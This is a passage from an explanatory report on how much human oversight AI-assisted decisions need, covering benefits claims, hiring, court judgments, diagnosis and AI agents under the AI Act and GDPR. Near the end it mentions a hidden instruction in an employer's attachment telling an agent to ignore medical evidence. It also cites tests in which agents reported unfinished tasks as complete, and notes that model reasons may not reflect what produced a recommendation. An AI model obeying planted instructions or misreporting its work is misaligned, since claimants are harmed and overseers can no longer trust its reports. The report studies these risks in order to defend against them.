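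A useful record also shows what information the officer had. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion among users of a European Commission forum, suggests recording the recommendation, the confidence score, the model version, the other information available and whether the person could still intervene. For the warehouse worker's claim, the office should add which documents the officer opened and what she changed in the draft. Jerry and colleagues would also log what triggered a review, which helps an office check whether its triggers work.

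Detailed records take staff time and store sensitive claimant data in another place. They also let managers watch officers closely. If managers use the records to punish disagreement with the tool, officers will follow it and write reasons that look safe. Even an honest record has limits, since an officer can open the doctor's note without reading it.

### Checking the overseers

Laux proposes building distrust into institutions, because the people who oversee AI may themselves be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust partly because elections, courts and divided powers protect citizens if officials fail. A benefits office would similarly tell claimants how it tests its officers, instead of asking them to trust that an officer is involved.

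For Laux, auditors and appeal bodies need checking as well as officers. An officer may be too busy to read the file, while an auditor may go easy on an office in the hope of getting the next contract. Laux draws six principles from democratic theory, which could apply to the benefits office as follows:

- **Justification:** The office explains in writing why it uses the tool and tests whether its officers can oversee it.
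- **Periodical mandates:** It changes its outside auditors from time to time so that they do not become too close to it.
- **Collective decisions:** Several people decide where one person's mistake or bad motive could do serious harm.
- **Limited powers:** No single body controls the whole system of oversight, and auditors can check each other.
- **Accountability:** Claimants can appeal and can challenge poor oversight.
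- **Transparency:** The office publishes the results of its tests in a form that ordinary people can understand.

These principles can conflict. When an auditor leaves after two years, the next one has to acquire the same knowledge, so Laux would balance rotation against a minimum level of competence. Tests also require agreement on what a good result is, so in disputed cases of "good cause" a precise score could make the result look more certain than it is.

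Laux, writing in 2023 about the draft AI Act, makes an argument about institutions and does not report an experiment. Public test results would probably have the most practical value, because a claimant's lawyer could use them to challenge an office whose officers miss half of the planted errors. But they could encourage the office to choose easy tests. An outside auditor should therefore select the planted cases, and the office should publish both how many errors officers caught and how often they wrongly changed correct recommendations.

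Distrust can also make officers less free to disagree. The office can reduce this risk by first using test results to correct the tool, the training and the caseload, and by examining an individual officer's work only if a problem persists.

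## How much human involvement suits which decision?

A person should usually decide a case individually if the law leaves real room for judgement, or if a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. If the rule leaves no such room and the result is easy to check, audits and appeals may protect people better than a hurried official approving each case. A single benefit claim can involve both kinds of decision. AI agents complicate the choice because they can settle much of a case in small steps before an official sees it.

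### Five answers

The strictest option is for a person to decide every case. AESIA comes close to this for high-risk uses, since it would have an official validate each proposed amount of family aid. Similarly, *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that human review in recruitment has to cover every candidate, not just those with high scores. Individual review protects people who would never object, such as a claimant who does not know that the tool missed her doctor's note. But an office can promise individual review without having the staff to do it properly. The Los Angeles court formally decided every case, yet it granted all 92 default judgments in the audit.

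A narrower approach requires human involvement only for adverse decisions. In *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. This reserves reviewers' time for the decisions that hurt people. However, if the aid runs out before reviewers finish the queue, the people still waiting get nothing, so someone also has to oversee the order of the queue.

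Another answer is that human involvement should rise with risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes this approach, requiring federal institutions to assess a system's impact before they use it and assign it to one of four impact levels.

| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
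| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None required | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | None required | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | The institution's deputy head |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | As for level III | The Treasury Board |

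The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers tools that only assist an officer. Kandikatla and Radeljić also defend matching oversight to risk, and the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing. This lets reviewers spend their time where mistakes do the most harm. The main weakness is that a risk level measures how bad a mistake would be, but not whether a person would catch it. People can also disagree about which level applies. An office could describe the loss of three months' benefit as short-term and reversible, which would put the decision in level II, where no human decision is required. A claimant who lost her home as a result would disagree with that description.

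People could instead handle only the exceptions. In one of Kandikatla and Radeljić's examples, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes to experts any that it cannot interpret or whose seriousness is in doubt. The experts then have more time for difficult cases. But the system has to identify those cases itself, so mistakes it makes with high confidence never reach a person.

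Some laws let a tool decide and a person hear objections. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says Britain's reformed rules permit more automation if organisations inform people and let them request human intervention and contest the result. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* reports that California's new privacy rules let consumers appeal significant automated decisions and ask for human review. Most people then get a quick answer, and those who object can supply facts that the file lacked. But many wronged people do not object. Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 40 of them wrongly. If a quarter of those 40 claimants appeal and the reviewer corrects 80% of the appealed cases, 8 people get their benefit and 32 do not.

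Green and Huq would have institutions oversee the tool instead of relying on people to review each output. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single file shows, and requiring prior approval makes the people who choose a tool justify it. Their approach helps least when a person's case is unusual, because there may be no one to hear her reasons. If she is wrongly denied money, an audit may find the mistake long after she needed it.

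An office can combine these answers. One that reviews every refusal, for example, still needs audits to find out whether the review works.

### Criteria for choosing, and where they conflict

*When Not to Automate* (2026) provides a form for making part of this choice. An organisation rates each task for the expert judgement it requires, how often exceptions occur and how serious an error would be. It also records whether regulation requires a person and what reversing a decision would cost in euros. Writing this down makes the organisation's assumptions visible, but a benefits office might enter the cost of correcting a payment and leave out the rent that the claimant could not pay because of the error.

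Six criteria do most to separate the five answers.

| Criterion | Favours a person deciding each case | Favours another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Later correction would not repair the harm | A mistake is minor and quickly put right |
| Discretion | The law sets an open standard | The law sets a closed rule |
| Ease of checking | A reviewer can compare the output with the documents | Checking means repeating the whole task |
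| Caseload | Each case can get enough time | Review would become a formality |
| Ability to object | The person may not notice or contest a mistake | The person gets clear reasons and an easy way to object |
| Measured performance | Reviewers prevent more harm than they cause | Reviewers make results worse |

Choosing the level of human involvement is hardest when a decision could ruin someone's health or finances, but tests show that human reviewers make such decisions worse. People want a human to check these decisions, but the check then harms the people it should protect. The organisation should first try changing the reviewers' role, for example by having them make their own assessment before they see the tool's answer. If reviewers still make the results worse, the organisation needs a reason other than accuracy to keep them, such as the applicant's interest in being heard.

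Discretion also conflicts with measurement, because there is no list of correct answers for testing whether officers rightly judged an unprecedented reason for resigning to be good cause. The last criterion therefore gives little guidance on the questions where a person's authority matters most. The office can still test part of the task, such as whether officers find the doctor's note.

A wrong refusal is no less harmful when the office has a heavy caseload, so the caseload does not justify giving claimants less protection. It does limit what the office can honestly promise, but managers can ease the load by hiring staff or automating less serious work.

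Reversibility depends on whether people can object. Every refusal in the example above could legally be reversed, but only 8 of the 40 wrong ones were. An office that calls a decision reversible should therefore count how many mistakes it reverses.

It makes sense to settle the legal limits first, then use discretion and severity to set the minimum human role. The other criteria help more with organising that role. An office that starts with caseload will be tempted to justify having no human review.

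### Lessons from administrative law on delegation

An office that leaves part of a decision to a tool needs rules for doing so. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for such rules in US administrative law. Congress gives powers to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their original purpose, and courts review decisions whose substance they may not fully understand. An office that uses a capable LLM faces a similar problem. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, so applying the analysis to benefits decisions extends it beyond its subject, and Caputo describes it as preliminary.

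Caputo's first relevant lesson is that delegation should be specific and limited. The US Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts expect Congress to be especially explicit about questions of major importance. A benefits office could ask a tool to check whether a claimant has twelve months of contributions, because that task has a clear limit, unlike deciding who deserves support. The office could also leave some questions entirely to people, such as how to treat a reason for resigning that no court or agency has considered.

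When outsiders can't see how an expert body decides, procedural rules can partly make up for it. American courts check whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not a justification it made up later. A benefits office can apply the first test to an LLM by logging which documents the model processed. The second test is harder to apply, because the model's written reasons may not show what produced its recommendation. Caputo suggests that interpretability research and monitoring of chains of thought could one day give us more insight into LLMs than we have into human officials. The experiments with planted hints suggest that an office should not count on this yet. Instead, it can require the officer to give her own reasons, provided she forms them before she reads the tool's draft.

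Caputo also values participation, because people affected by a decision often know things that officials do not. Before deciding, the benefits office could send the warehouse worker the tool's list of facts and ask her what is missing. She might quickly notice that it omits her doctor's note. This would delay the decision by a few days and be less helpful to claimants who struggle with official letters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reasons, participation and review as basic requirements for AI in public administration, alongside accuracy and efficiency.

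But Caputo does not regard reliance on someone else's expertise as a failure. A legislature that tried to do all its agencies' work would do its own work badly. By the same reasoning, an officer does not need to count contributions again after a well-tested tool has counted them, if this gives her time to telephone the claimant. The analogy is weaker on responsibility, because a government can dismiss an agency's head but cannot hold an LLM to account. The officials who delegate a task to an LLM therefore have to answer for the result.

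### Ranking job applicants

The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and shows a hiring manager the ten candidates it rates most suitable. The manager glances at the list and invites all ten to interview.

The AI Act lists the use of AI to rank job candidates as high-risk. From December 2027, the employer will need competent people to oversee the tool and will have to tell candidates about it. The GDPR already applies. Nobody considered the other 490 candidates, so their rejections are probably solely automated and lawful only under an exception. The law lets the employer decide whether to use a ranking at all, when the manager sees it and how long anyone spends on each CV.

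The criteria conflict sharply in CV screening. Rejected candidates can hardly object, because they rarely learn why they failed or how they compare with others. That favours having a person read every CV, but at four minutes each this would take about 33 hours. The American CV experiment also suggests that review does little about bias if the reviewer sees the ranking first.

One employer may not be able to find bias by auditing its own shortlists. If half of the 500 applicants are women, a shortlist of four women and six men is very little evidence of bias, because a fair random draw would produce four women or fewer more than a third of the time. The provider is better placed to compare results across many employers, or to test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity.

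By these criteria, it is therefore better to audit the tool before use and then have a person consider every applicant without a ranking. The tool could extract the evidence on each requirement, with links to the CV, and the recruiter could judge it. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter reviews all the scores and profiles, can consult the CVs and weighs the tool's recommendations. An employer without enough time for this could advertise stricter minimum requirements, such as a particular licence, so that fewer people apply and more of the sorting follows a published rule.

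### Refusing a benefit

If the benefits officer's tool recommends outcomes, the AI Act will require her office to assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell claimants about it. The GDPR already requires her to consider a refusal properly before it takes effect, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises automated decisions. Managers still choose how many claims she handles, whether she sees the recommendation before assessing the claim herself and whether a colleague reviews refusals.

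The severity of a refusal and the claimant's weak position are both reasons to have a human decide every refusal. Judging whether the warehouse worker had good cause to resign also takes discretion. The officer should decide this from the documents and any phone calls before she sees a recommendation, and the tool could then check her draft for omissions.

By contrast, the tool can count a claimant's months of contributions, and the office can show her the figures so that she can correct any errors. If national law permits, the office could also approve clear claims automatically and audit a sample. Claimants would get their money sooner and officers would have more time for possible refusals, much as under *AllotNet*'s rule.

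An office that automates grants but not refusals will pay some claims that it should have refused, and may later demand the money back. It therefore needs a fair rule for claimants who gave accurate information and relied on its decision.

### Drafting a judgment

The European Commission classifies tools that draft judgments as high-risk, including tools that draft only the reasoning. National law generally reserves judgments for judges, but the AI Act does not settle whether a judge may read the draft before forming a view. Court managers can choose the software and its settings, but judicial independence limits their power to tell judges how to work. A rule that judges must decide before they see a draft may therefore need the judges' agreement or a change in procedural law.

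Nearly every criterion supports having a judge decide each case personally. The consequences can be severe, the law often leaves room for judgement, and nobody can look up whether a witness was honest. The main reason to involve judges less is their caseload.

It also matters whose reasons the judgment contains. In the Shenzhen court, the judge decides first, and an LLM then drafts reasons for the judge to revise. Caputo's lesson about true reasons comes from the review of agencies, not judges, but it points to a risk here. The model may supply a better argument than the one that persuaded the judge, and the losing party would then appeal against reasons that did not decide the case. A judge can reduce this risk by writing down the outcome and the main reasons before asking for a draft.

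Undisputed payment orders need less discretion, and software can help check whether the claim meets each legal requirement. The criteria favour a tool that links its findings to the case file, a judge with enough time to open the links, and random audits. A debtor's silence should not count as proof that the claim is sound, because many debtors do not respond to court papers and some of them may have valid objections.

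### Suggesting a diagnosis

If a diagnostic tool is a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it from August 2028. The Act requires effective oversight but does not require a doctor to confirm every suggestion. National law determines who may diagnose and treat patients. The hospital decides whether doctors see the tool's suggestion before they form their own view and what happens when they disagree.

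A missed disease can cause irreversible harm, which seems to favour leaving the final word to the doctor. But LLM systems have outperformed generalists in tests on difficult cases, so a doctor who freely overrides a good suggestion could make the result worse. The test cases were written or simulated, whereas a doctor can examine the patient, notice inconsistencies in their account and ask another question.

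The criteria favour two independent assessments, as in the breast-screening trial, with a further test or a specialist's opinion if they disagree. This catches more disease but can produce more false alarms. Suppose the doctor and the tool each wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 healthy patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 98 healthy patients will have further tests. That may be acceptable if the follow-up is a quick blood test, but not if it is risky surgery.

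Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research suggesting that patients who reason through a case with their doctor can prompt the doctor to examine AI output more critically. They add that the patient's contribution is mainly psychological, so it cannot replace a systematic check. They also warn that review causes delays in an emergency. The right amount of human involvement can therefore differ between two actions for the same patient. For example, a hospital could let a stroke alert summon the specialist team immediately but require a doctor's decision before anyone gives a drug.

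### When the adviser becomes an agent

Suppose the benefits office turns its tool into an agent that gathers evidence, contacts the claimant and issues routine letters. The officer still signs every refusal, so the office can truthfully say it has a human in the loop. But she no longer sees many of the decisions that shape the result.

| What the agent does | What the officer no longer decides | Can the office undo it? | Suitable oversight |
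|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the office's records | Which records are relevant | Yes | Logs and sample checks |
| Does not ask for a medical report | Whether health might explain the resignation | Yes, if someone notices | A fixed list of questions it must cover |
| Asks the claimant for documents | What to ask for and how long she has | Partly | Standard letters; an officer approves any others |
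| Writes to the employer | What the employer learns about her | No | An officer approves the message |
| Closes the claim because she did not reply | Whether her silence justifies ending it | Usually only if she complains | An officer decides |

The last letter may look like routine administration, but in effect it refuses the benefit. If no officer considers it, it is likely to be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The choice not to request a medical report is harder to notice, because the file looks complete and even an officer who reads every page cannot see what the agent did not request.

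*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes applying Canada's rules to agents by linking each agent to a responsible official and requiring it to refer the final decision to a person. This is a useful minimum, but it would not by itself return the earlier choices about evidence to human control.

Nannini and colleagues propose choosing the form of oversight separately for each action. An organisation first classifies the agent's work in four layers, from the general field down to the particular action. In the benefits office, these might be social security, unemployment claims, requests for evidence, and one email to one employer. Each action inherits the risks of the layers above it. The system then selects the oversight based on these risks and on current information, such as how confident the model is and whom the action affects. Two emails of the same type could therefore need different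 oversight if one contains medical details.

People can oversee an agent by reviewing its actions afterwards, intervening during them or monitoring it continuously. The agent has to wait for confirmation before an irreversible action, such as emailing a third party, if reviewing the action afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to people's safety or rights. Nannini and colleagues would let it continue with steps that do not depend on the answer, so one unapproved email would not stop the whole claim. They do not read Article 14 as requiring approval of every action, because the measures it requires must be "appropriate and proportionate".

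They would also place the limits outside the language model. An instruction such as "do not contact employers" is unreliable because the model may not follow it. If the agent only needs to read messages, the office should not give it the technical ability to send them. The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has yet built all of it. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues knew of no system that selected the right oversight for each individual action.

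Sending every action to the officer would not solve the problem. If the agent takes 12 actions on each of 60 claims a day, she would have to approve 720 actions in eight hours, which leaves 40 seconds for each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that routing every action to a reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) favour agents that work with people over fully autonomous ones, partly because responsibility is then clearer, but they acknowledge that evaluations often ignore how much work this creates for people.

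Article 14 fits agents awkwardly for another reason. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the article's list of abilities assumes that an overseer can understand the system's behaviour in real time, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An officer who stops the agent after it emails the employer cannot undo what the employer has learned from the email.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. A person first writes down the agent's rules, its priorities and the conditions under which it must ask for help. The agent then works within these limits, and the person later inspects what it did and revises the limits. At the benefits office, one rule might be that the agent asks every claimant about health, and one condition might be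 that it hands the case to an officer if a claimant mentions violence at home.

The written priorities matter because an agent can perform each step well and still defeat the purpose of the work. It could send every letter on time, in polite and accurate language, and close hundreds of claims because people did not understand what they had to do. Baum and colleagues argue that agents need guidance on the wider aims of their work as well as on individual actions. They would hold the person who sets the rules answerable even when she was not at fault. Being answerable here means owing an explanation, which is a separate question from blame or compensation.

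Baum and colleagues consider this approach compatible with Article 14, but leave open whether an office that writes detailed rules for its agent might substantially modify the system and so take on a provider's duties. They also concede that written rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Their account covers one person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to an institution. A benefits office would need that work because managers would write the rules, officers would handle the referrals, and perhaps nobody would feel responsible for the whole.

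Security is another reason for the office to keep people involved. Nannini and colleagues describe a "rule of 2" that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under the rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and independent action that affects people. The benefits agent would combine all three, since it reads whatever claimants and employers send, handles medical records and can close claims. An employer's attachment could contain a hidden instruction to ignore the doctor's note. The office could remove one of the three by letting the agent prepare letters but not send them.

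Inspection afterwards depends on useful records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may satisfy part of the Act's duty to record events and still fail to support oversight, if supervisors cannot connect its entries to the question they are investigating. A list of sent emails does not show whether the agent considered a medical explanation for the resignation. The office cannot rely on the agent's own account either, because Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. To find out whether the agent neglects medical evidence, a supervisor would have to repeat the inquiry for a random sample of claims, starting with a call to each claimant.
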